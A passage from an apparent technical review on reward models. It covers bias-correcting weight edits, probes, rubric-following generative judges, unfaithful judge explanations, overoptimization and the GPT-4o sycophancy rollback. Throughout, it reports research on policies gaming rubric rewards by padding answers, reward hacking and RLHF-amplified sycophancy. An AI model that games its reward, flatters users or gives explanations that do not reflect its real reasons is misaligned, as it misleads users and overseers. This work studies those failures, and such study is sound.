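| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length trend estimated and subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the trade-off between easy and hard cases. In FsfairX, it does so by changing very little, editing only 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons. In a smaller reward model they edited 21,500, and accuracy rose by 1.9 points on the hard part but fell by 0.5 on the easy part. The crude penalty per character scored best overall for both models. The neuron edit looked better when the reward models labelled training data for language models. It raised the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four combinations of reward model and language model.

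The method that Liu and colleagues call BiasReducer goes back to the final layer. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues train one feature of an autoencoder to follow a simple measurement, such as word count, and for most attributes they also use rewrites that raise or lower it. Another feature absorbs changes that all rewrites share, which serves much the same purpose as the second rewrite in RATE. They then compute C, the direction in which hidden states move as the feature's value rises across real answers, and edit the reward weights along it:

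$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

This is the same operation as null-space projection, with C in place of p and λ in place of α, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. BiasReducer adds a way of choosing the edits. For each attribute, it sets λ to the value that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the dataset's rewards vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the edits with the best combined ranks. This requires answers and scores but no preference labels. A sample of 100 examples led to the same choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials.

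Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for superficial preferences, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built themselves. The better of two retraining methods reached 56.8%, 71.6% and 37.6% on the same three benchmarks, respectively. Choosing edits for each dataset usually helped, though on RM-Bench a single edit fixed in advance raised accuracy slightly more (6.6 points) than one chosen for the dataset (6.2 points).

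These benchmarks favour strong corrections. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. Correcting FsfairX added 30 points on the hard part of RM-Bench without changing overall accuracy. BiasReducer's limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against overcorrection, as does a test in which Liu and colleagues trained two language models on the edited rewards. Both wrote less padding than with the original rewards, and a language-model judge rated one model's answers slightly better than before and the other's equally good.

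Choosing edits by dataset makes scores harder to interpret. The same answer to the same prompt can get different scores in different datasets, because the surrounding answers determine which edits apply. Anyone who wants to predict a score has to know which edits are active.

### Represented but not used

Probes can also reveal which criteria a reward model represents. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark for this, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model and train a small linear classifier on its final hidden states to predict human ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. If the classifier does well on new answers, the hidden state contains information about that criterion.

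In the easier version, with two labels per criterion, FsfairX averaged 76.4%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that doesn't produce rewards, averaged 75.2%. So most of what the probes detect in a reward model could have been there before preference training. Reward training also doesn't always make a criterion easier to detect. Two reward models scored only 54.5% on harmlessness, while general-purpose language models of similar size scored 78.1% and 68.7%.

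Some of the high scores may mean very little. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, most likely because about 91% of the test answers have the same label and the classifiers learned to always give that label.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that a criterion affects the reward. In the example with two numbers, the edited weights were (0, 1). A probe could still read an answer's length perfectly from the first number, but the reward would ignore it. In general, moving a hidden state by a distance d along a direction p changes the reward by

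$$\Delta r = d\,(w \cdot p)$$

A probe can find p, the direction that represents a property in the hidden state, without using w, the reward weights. If p is at right angles to w, the property has no effect on the reward, however clearly the hidden state represents it.

For each criterion, Huo and colleagues group rated answers into clusters and measure how far a new answer's hidden state lies from the centre of each cluster. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that criterion, but the distance doesn't depend on the reward weights. Flipping the sign of every reward weight would reverse all the model's preferences and leave the distances unchanged. They also used these distances to judge how far to trust each reward, which improved a trained language model's win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 points. The distances may therefore be a good guide to a reward's reliability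 without explaining what produced the reward.

Liu and colleagues ran a comparison that separates the two questions better. For each attribute, they edited the reward weights along the direction that the autoencoder's decoder assigns to the feature, instead of the direction C. Accuracy on the three benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6 to 16 points for a single edit along C. The decoder's direction helps rebuild the hidden state, but the rewards apparently depend on it very little. C works better because it includes everything in the hidden state that changes with the attribute in real answers. For length, that could include thoroughness, which a developer would probably want to keep.

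## Rubrics and written reasoning

Generative reward models let a developer write down a criterion, such as penalising padding but not thoroughness, instead of editing hidden states. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a generative one keeps the language model's ability to write. It takes the question, the answer and the criteria as text, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict, which a program extracts and uses as the reward.

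A developer could change what a reward model rewards by editing its rubric, and could find out why an answer got its score by reading the model's written reasoning. This works only if the model follows the rubric and the reasoning it writes is what produced the score, and researchers have tested both conditions.

### How R3 works

Anugraha and colleagues built R3 to answer these complaints. They describe the model as a function:

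$$f(t, i, a, r) = (e, s)$$

The inputs are a task description t, the user's question i, one or more answers a, and a rubric r. The outputs are an explanation e and a score s. The score can be a whole number from 1 to 5 for a single answer, a choice between two answers, or a true-or-false verdict.

They built the training data in five steps:

1. They gathered more than 4 million examples from 45 public datasets. They grouped similar examples into clusters and drew a varied sample of 20,000.
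2. They gave every example a rubric. If a single-answer example had none, GPT-4.1 mini wrote one.
3. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning, a short explanation and a score for each example. GPT-4.1 mini shortened the longest pieces of reasoning.
4. They discarded every example where DeepSeek-R1's score differed from the dataset's label, which left about 14,000.
5. For a smaller, harder set, they also discarded examples that a 4-billion-parameter model got right five times out of five without reasoning. This left about 4,000.

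They then fine-tuned several language models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, explanations and scores.

A model can learn little about following a rubric from most of this data. About 78% of the 14,000 examples are pairs of answers, and the rubric for each pair states only that one answer is better than the other, using one of three wordings. Any criterion for choosing between them has to come from the task description. In one example, that criterion is factual accuracy.

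### One answer under two rubrics

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used a rubric to score a single answer. The user asks how many prime numbers there are between 1 and 100, and mentions a debate over whether it is 25, 26 or 27. The answer states that there are 30 and that the debate is baseless. The rubric rates correctness from 1, for an entirely false conclusion, to 5, for a wholly correct one. DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer a 1, explaining that the true number is 25 and that the answer doesn't list the primes.

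Suppose a debating coach scores the same answer for decisiveness instead. Her rubric gives 1 to a speaker who won't commit and 5 to one who picks a number and dismisses the alternatives, so the answer should now get a 5. An ordinary reward model can't give both scores. A generative model can, but if its training has taught it to mark down false answers, it might give the answer a 2 for decisiveness as well.

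### R3's results

On RM-Bench, training raised the accuracy of all three sizes of Qwen3, the main language model that Anugraha and colleagues started from:

| Parameters | Before training | After training on 14,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 74.0% | 80.6% |
| 8 billion | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| 14 billion | 81.5% | 84.0% |

All three models outperformed their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 78.8%, perhaps because the fourth step had removed many of the teacher's mistakes. ArmoRM scored 67.7%. On the original RewardBench, however, the largest of the three models scored 89.6%, below ArmoRM at 90.4% and a scalar Skywork model with 27 billion parameters at 93.8%.

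The training also made some judgements worse. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether a news summary is faithful to its article fell from 75.9% to 66.7%, and the two larger models also got worse at this task. Faithfulness is a true-or-false judgement, and only about 5% of the training examples have that format.

To see which parts of the data mattered, Anugraha and colleagues left out one at a time and retrained the 14-billion-parameter model, using a cheaper form of fine-tuning. They tested it on RM-Bench and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems:

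| Left out | RM-Bench | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5% | 91.9% |
| Short explanation | 83.1% | 91.7% |
| Rubric | 76.3% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 71.2% | 79.8% |

The long reasoning mattered most for accuracy. The short explanation meant for users made almost no difference, and Anugraha and colleagues kept it only to make the output easier to interpret. The drop in accuracy without rubrics is harder to explain, since the rubrics for pairs contain no criteria. They may have helped by clarifying what kind of verdict the model should give.

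### Following a stated principle

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to follow written principles. They wrote 200 principles, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, and used 150 for training and 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. The model takes one principle, one prompt and several answers, then outputs its written reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking.

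On RABench it ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the Qwen3 model it was built on and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. The comparison favours GPT-4.1, which was one of the four language models whose consensus supplied the right answers. But FsfairX, a scalar model not trained to follow principles, scored 71.4%. Many of the principles probably describe qualities that good answers have anyway, such as coherent thought, so a reward model can score well without relying much on the principle.

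A stronger test uses the hard part of RM-Bench, where the right answer is plain and the wrong one is long and well formatted. Yu and colleagues varied the priority their principle gave to correctness over length. Their model was right 82.5% of the time when told to judge only correctness, and 81.6% when told to consider length only if two answers were equally correct. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave correctness and length equal importance.

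Even an untrained model seems to benefit from such an instruction. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on the hard part when Yu and colleagues told it to put accuracy before style and length, compared with 63.5% in Anugraha and colleagues' tests, which used their own prompts. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but stating the priority seems to account for a good part of the gap.

The wording of a principle also matters. A principle that only listed two aims, accuracy and detail, sometimes did worse than the empty statement "Good responses are preferred." Yu and colleagues got the best results by adding rules for when aims conflict, such as always ranking a correct short answer above an incorrect detailed one.

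RewardAnything also needed reinforcement learning. When it was trained by imitation on the same data, its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 62.3%. Anugraha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped R3 much less, adding only 0.3 points on RM-Bench and taking 112 hours on one chip, compared with 8 hours for imitation. The likely reason for the difference is that R3's data included written reasoning to imitate, while RewardAnything's contained only scores and rankings. R3 also fell below its starting model when its training data had no reasoning.

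### Models that write their own criteria

Other generative models produce the criteria themselves. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes RM-R1 as a model that first derives a rubric and then judges the answers by it. The figures in *RM-R1* (2025) show where this helps. On RM-Bench, they compare with a scalar Skywork model as follows:

| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
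|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion, ordinary base model | 66.6% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 92.6% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion, reasoning base model | 64.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% | 85.3% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion, reasoning base model | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 95.4% |

Among models of similar size, writing out the reasoning helped a lot in maths but did little for code and nothing for chat or safety. A judge that writes can check a solution by working through the problem step by step, while a scalar model has to do so without writing anything down. A dangerous answer is usually easier to recognise than a mistake in maths. Much of the gain in maths also came from the base model, which had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

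DeepSeek-GRM is a reward model that writes its own principles and then critiques answers based on them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) runs it several times on the same answers, with different principles each time, and combines the results by voting. A second reward model can improve the result further. The paper reports that repeated sampling could raise accuracy more than using a larger model. But the final reward then depends on several lists of principles, so a user can't find out why an answer won by reading one explanation.

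Models like these also give the user less control than R3 does, unless she edits the criteria they produce. Yu and colleagues object that automatically choosing a principle ignores the variety of human preferences, since two people can reasonably rank the same answers differently.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks answers by hard rules first, then breaks ties by their average score on principles that an answer can meet to varying degrees. About 41 to 42% of benchmark pairs tied on the hard rules. The principles were a weak guide in those pairs. The better answer scored higher on them only 58 to 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

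### Does the written reason produce the verdict?

A written reason can be true, and match what a human expert would write, without having produced the verdict. R3's fourth step checks only the verdict, keeping any reasoning that ends in the right score, and a guess between two answers is right half the time. The figures Anugraha and colleagues report imply that DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the label in about 80% of pairs. It would reach 80% if it identified the better answer in 60% of pairs and guessed in the rest. A quarter of the pairs kept would then contain a justification for a guess.

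The filter is stricter for scores from 1 to 5, where a random guess is right only 20% of the time. About 41% of those examples passed.

Anugraha and colleagues also rated 93 pieces of the reasoning themselves, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. R3 therefore learned from reasoning that was mostly accurate, but these ratings don't show whether the scores depended on it.

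A reward model can reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often generative reward models did so, counting correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match a reference judgement. They found that how well the reasons matched strongly predicted how well a policy performed after training on the reward model, beyond what verdict accuracy predicted. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that training on verdicts alone made the models' reasons agree less with human ones. Rewarding that agreement as well reversed the decline and raised accuracy on two benchmarks by 5% on average, to 87.1% on RM-Bench.

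These are good reasons to train on explanations as well as verdicts. But both measures compare a model's reasons with someone else's. A judge could learn to write exactly what an expert would write about two answers and still choose the longer one because of its length.

Finding the cause of a judge's verdict takes an experiment. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary. They told the judge that one came from a language model and the other from an older program that copies sentences from the document. The labels carried no information about quality, so they should not have affected the verdict or the explanation.

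The labels affected both the judges' verdicts and their explanations. In one test, the judges first saw swapped labels and were then given the supposedly true ones. After the correction, all five judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases. In another test, Tapwal and colleagues looked only at cases where the labels hadn't changed the verdict. About 43% of one judge's explanations still fitted the labels, as did 25 to 35% of another's and 10% or less of those from the other three. If a judge reaches the same verdict without a label but its explanation fits the label, the explanation probably doesn't give the real reason for the verdict.

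Asking the judges to reason through criteria didn't solve this. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the judges' choices moved towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was 9 to 14 points, even though padding makes a summary less concise.

A stricter procedure worked better. The judges first had to write notes on each criterion, quoting the text, and couldn't change them afterwards. They then scored the summaries from the notes alone. Padding now shifted their choices by at most 2 points, and learning the true labels changed 5 to 22% of verdicts. Part of the improvement came from ties, which the judges declared for 82 to 94% of the paraphrased pairs. Ties were correct for those pairs, but too many would leave a policy with little to learn from. The judges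 were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and judged only summaries.

Researchers can also test whether the reasoning matters by removing it. Without it, RewardAnything's accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9% to 73.9%, so its verdicts depend on writing something first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the effect varies with the judge. On difficult comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent when they had to answer immediately, while a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved slightly. Those few may have reached the same verdicts without writing an explanation.

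Removing the reasoning can make the scores worse even if its content doesn't matter, because writing also gives the model more steps of computation. A more direct test would change one claim in the middle of the reasoning. For example, if the written claim determines R3's score, editing its notes on the prime numbers to say that 30 is correct should raise the score from 1 to 5.

### Does a new rubric change the verdict?

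The prime-number answer should get a different score when the rubric asks for decisiveness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this kind of change on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. A language model reversed the criterion in each rubric, so answers that met the original would now fail, and the researchers checked the reversals by hand. The judge changed its verdict accordingly in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

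This is a harsh test, since a reversed medical criterion may reward bad medicine. If a judge still gives credit for an emergency warning when the rubric penalises one, it may be applying what it learned about good medical answers. That could be a useful safeguard against a careless rubric. But it also means that the rubric doesn't fully control the reward, and when a judge's scores match a sensible rubric, a developer can't tell whether the judge used the rubric at all.

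A smaller change keeps the criteria but reverses the numbering, so that "wholly correct" scores 1 instead of 5 and "entirely false" scores 5. Converting the scores back should then give the original results. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) compared the disagreement this caused with the disagreement between two ordinary runs of the same judge. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale never caused less disagreement than repeating the run, and every judge was affected at least somewhat. Judges seem to associate high numbers with good answers even when the rubric defines them otherwise.

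Judges also fill in what a rubric leaves out. Suppose answer A meets three of a rubric's five criteria and answer B meets the other two. Unless the rubric ranks or weights the criteria, it doesn't determine which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested judges on such conflicts under an explicit rule that one answer wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. Under that rule, neither A nor B wins. The judges still made 577 choices that the rule didn't support and that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Each time, they picked the answer that met more criteria, even though the instructions had ruled this out.

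This affects interpretability as well as control. A user can read the rubric and all five verdicts and still not know why A won, because the deciding rule isn't written anywhere. The researchers found that even an advanced reasoning model didn't state its trade-offs when it judged real answers with an incomplete rubric.

These failures are consistent with Yu and colleagues' results, because a judge that already prefers correct answers will readily follow an instruction to put correctness first. Judges have more difficulty with criteria that go against their training, and benchmarks such as RABench seem to contain few of these. *MetaRubric* (2026) offers a way to build realistic test cases of this kind. A language model changes one fact in a prompt and records which criteria should change as a result. If the new fact is that a patient is pregnant, for example, the criterion about safe medicines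 should change but the one about politeness should not. Researchers can then detect a judge that ignores the rubric without asking it to reward bad medical advice.

### Policies that satisfy the rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train policies on questions whose answers no program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. The model sorts the criteria into essential points, important points, optional extras and common mistakes. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics are also useful for checkable questions, because they can penalise faulty steps in a solution that reaches the right answer.

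A judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here s_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to stating the maximum dose and a weight of 1 to each of five optional details. An answer that states the maximum dose but none of the details gets 0.5, and so does an answer that includes all the details but omits the maximum dose. *Rubrics as Rewards* defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the answer, but a weighted sum can't enforce that.

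Policies learn to exploit these gaps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a policy trained on rubrics with the model it started from. According to Shan and Shao, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

The rubrics explain much of this reversal. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. The trained policy met 42.5% of these, up from 27.6%, by writing longer answers with more claims. It did worse on criteria that require leaving something out. A stronger judge made fewer mistakes in applying the criteria, but the reversal remained because the rubrics barely covered padding, irrelevance or factual drift.

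*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in medicine. After training on a rubric, a policy's coverage of the points it was supposed to mention rose by 5.5 percentage points, but its score on criteria written by physicians fell by 28.1 points, from 54.1 to 26.0. When the judge came from the same family as the one used in training, the measured drop was only 8.2 points and the gain in coverage was much larger, at 17.7 points.

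This is why researchers try to grade policies with a different judge from the one that trained them. *Rubric Dropout* grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, then measures the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. If that share grows during training, the policy is learning to satisfy one particular judge, although the paper notes that the stronger judge can also be wrong. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list.

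Leaving criteria out of a rubric can't add one that is missing, so *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training begins. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) argues that language models are better at producing candidate criteria than at choosing the ones that matter. If so, repairing a rubric depends partly on choosing the right criteria from those a model produces.

### What a written criterion is good for

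Defenders of rubrics can concede much of this. Anugraha and colleagues claim that an explicit rubric is easy to inspect and change, which is true even if the judge's reasoning is imperfect. If a policy starts writing padded answers, its developers can see that the rubric doesn't penalise padding and add a criterion that does. With an ordinary reward model, they would first have to discover that it favours long answers, then collect new data or edit its hidden states.

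*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the effect of one such correction. When the researchers added a criterion for whether the answer was appropriate and trained the policy again, it scored 34.2 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 without the added criterion. The correction was easy to make, but it recovered less than a third of the score lost in the original training.

A written explanation can be useful in the same way, even if it didn't produce the score. A user who sees only a score of 1 has nothing to check. If the explanation includes the claim that there are 25 primes below 100, she can check that claim without knowing what happened inside the model, and she has grounds to reject the verdict if the claim is wrong.

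This defence is weakest for qualities that people recognise but can't put into words, such as what makes a letter of condolence good, because people can only dispute criteria that someone has written down.

### What it costs

Written judgements also take far more computation. R3's training examples average about 500 words of input and 730 words of output. A scalar model of the same size would read the input once and return a number. The generative model processes about two and a half times as many words and has to write its output one token at a time, which takes roughly a thousand steps.

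The cost grows when the judge has many answers to compare. A model that only compares pairs needs up to 45 comparisons to rank ten answers. Yu and colleagues avoid this by having their model score all ten in one go. Single-answer scoring also avoids it, but R3 has only five scores to give, so at least some of 16 answers to the same prompt must tie. Anugraha and colleagues trained a small policy this way, comparing 16 answers per prompt, and it took about 88 hours on four high-end chips. DPO took about 4 hours. (The 88 hours include writing the answers as well as judging them.)

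Detailed rubrics make judging more expensive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time to avoid the halo effect, so 20 criteria and 16 answers require 320 judgements per prompt. The study compares language models with decision models, which return a probability for each criterion and no explanation. Its subtitle describes the decision models as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places". If decision models generally make the same mistakes as language models, a developer who pays for a written judgement is mostly paying for the explanation.

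## What happens when a language model is trained on the score

The value of explaining a reward depends on how much harm an opaque reward does. The risk is greatest when developers train a policy on the reward, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highest, including kinds of answers that no labeller ever saw.

### The score rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising for a reward model's score goes wrong. Tracking real quality would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

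At first both scores rose. Beyond a certain point, the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score followed these formulas:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; R = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constant a sets the early gains and b the later losses. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to compute. With made-up values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, it looks like this:

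| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions at up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Larger policies peaked at about the same distance as smaller ones.

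The gold score at any given distance from the original policy was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Why quality falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in score is then a gain in quality, so a policy that gains 4 points in score gains 2 in quality. The noise makes quality rise less than the score, but never makes it fall.

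Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves away from the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a policy trained on a reward for length may write answers far longer than any the labellers compared, at which point extra length no longer improves them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Rubrics don't prevent the problem. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the judge used in training climbed to 72%.

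Not every error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes cases where quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. To predict what will happen, a developer therefore needs to know which behaviours the reward model's errors favour, not just that the model is imperfect. This is a question about interpretability.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the quality of models trained with these methods can start falling before the first pass through the training data is complete.

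More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in quality from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests optimising only until K reaches roughly ln M, because beyond that the policy moves further than the data can guide it.

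The experiments tested how peak quality depends on the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the square-root law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the relationship remains uncertain. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing answers, without human labels or policy training.

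Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore raise the score as much as going from two to four.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, although a more accurate reward model should train a better policy if errors cause overoptimisation. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified one reason the correlation is weak.

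Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below, and the adjustment grows with the difference. Suppose one reward model scores four typical answers 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.497, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.503. Both models rank the answers identically, so they are equally accurate, but training on the second barely changes the policy.

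Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the average squared distance of the policy's scores from their mean. It is 0.085 for the first model and 0.000005 for the second. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$\text{variance}^{-1/3}$$

which makes the minimum about 26 times as long for the second model. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can even teach faster than a perfect one, if it gives a much higher score to one particular good answer. (They prove this for a simplified policy that has a separate setting for every possible answer.)

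In their main experiment, they treated ArmoRM's score as the true reward and trained a small language model with several substitutes for it. They first put all the rewards on the same scale, so a low variance means that a reward model separates the policy's answers poorly, not that its scores are on a smaller scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on existing answers |
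|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on half of each kind | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on existing answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with the gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the substitute rewards raised true quality more than the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance, at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and negatively with accuracy alone. These figures are rough because the comparison involved only a handful of reward models, including the artificially compressed one.

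Accuracy still matters, because with longer training, true quality stopped improving sooner under the substitutes and could decline. For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between sampling and training. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor ones, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies.

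Some reward models that scored high on benchmarks did badly in training because they came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model varied from one policy to another. A general benchmark may therefore not show whether a particular policy will improve, so a developer who corrects a reward model's preferences has to check its scores on her own policy's answers.

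### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

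OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

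Adding a reward can have this effect even if nobody touches the existing one. Suppose a user states a false belief. The primary reward scores a correction 0.5 higher than agreement, and the feedback reward scores agreement 1.0 higher than a correction. The combined lead for the correction depends on the weights:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1.0 = +0.2 \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1.0 = -0.1$$

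Training magnifies these small leads. Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. By the formula for the best policy, the first set of weights lowers agreement to about 5%, and the second raises it to about 54%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into a general test. When training is gentle, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with false beliefs score higher on average than answers that correct them. When training is stronger, sycophancy can rise even if agreeing answers score lower on average, because a few of them score extremely high. The effect is small if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

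A developer could run this test before training, without examining the network's internals. She would have the original model answer questions that contain false beliefs, separate the answers that agree with the beliefs from those that correct them, and compare the average combined reward of the two groups. She would need the combined reward because the primary reward in the example favours corrections regardless of its weight.

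OpenAI doesn't report whether it ran such a test. It also doesn't identify the primary signal or the weights, or explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward, and it doesn't describe an experiment that removed one change at a time. The account is good evidence that combining rewards can go wrong, but we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

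*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar failure. A model's reward was the sum of separate rewards for searching, for citations that looked well grounded, for correct formatting and for the right answer. The model earned the rewards that were easy to get, and its total stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### The goblins

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in its answers and asked for them to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

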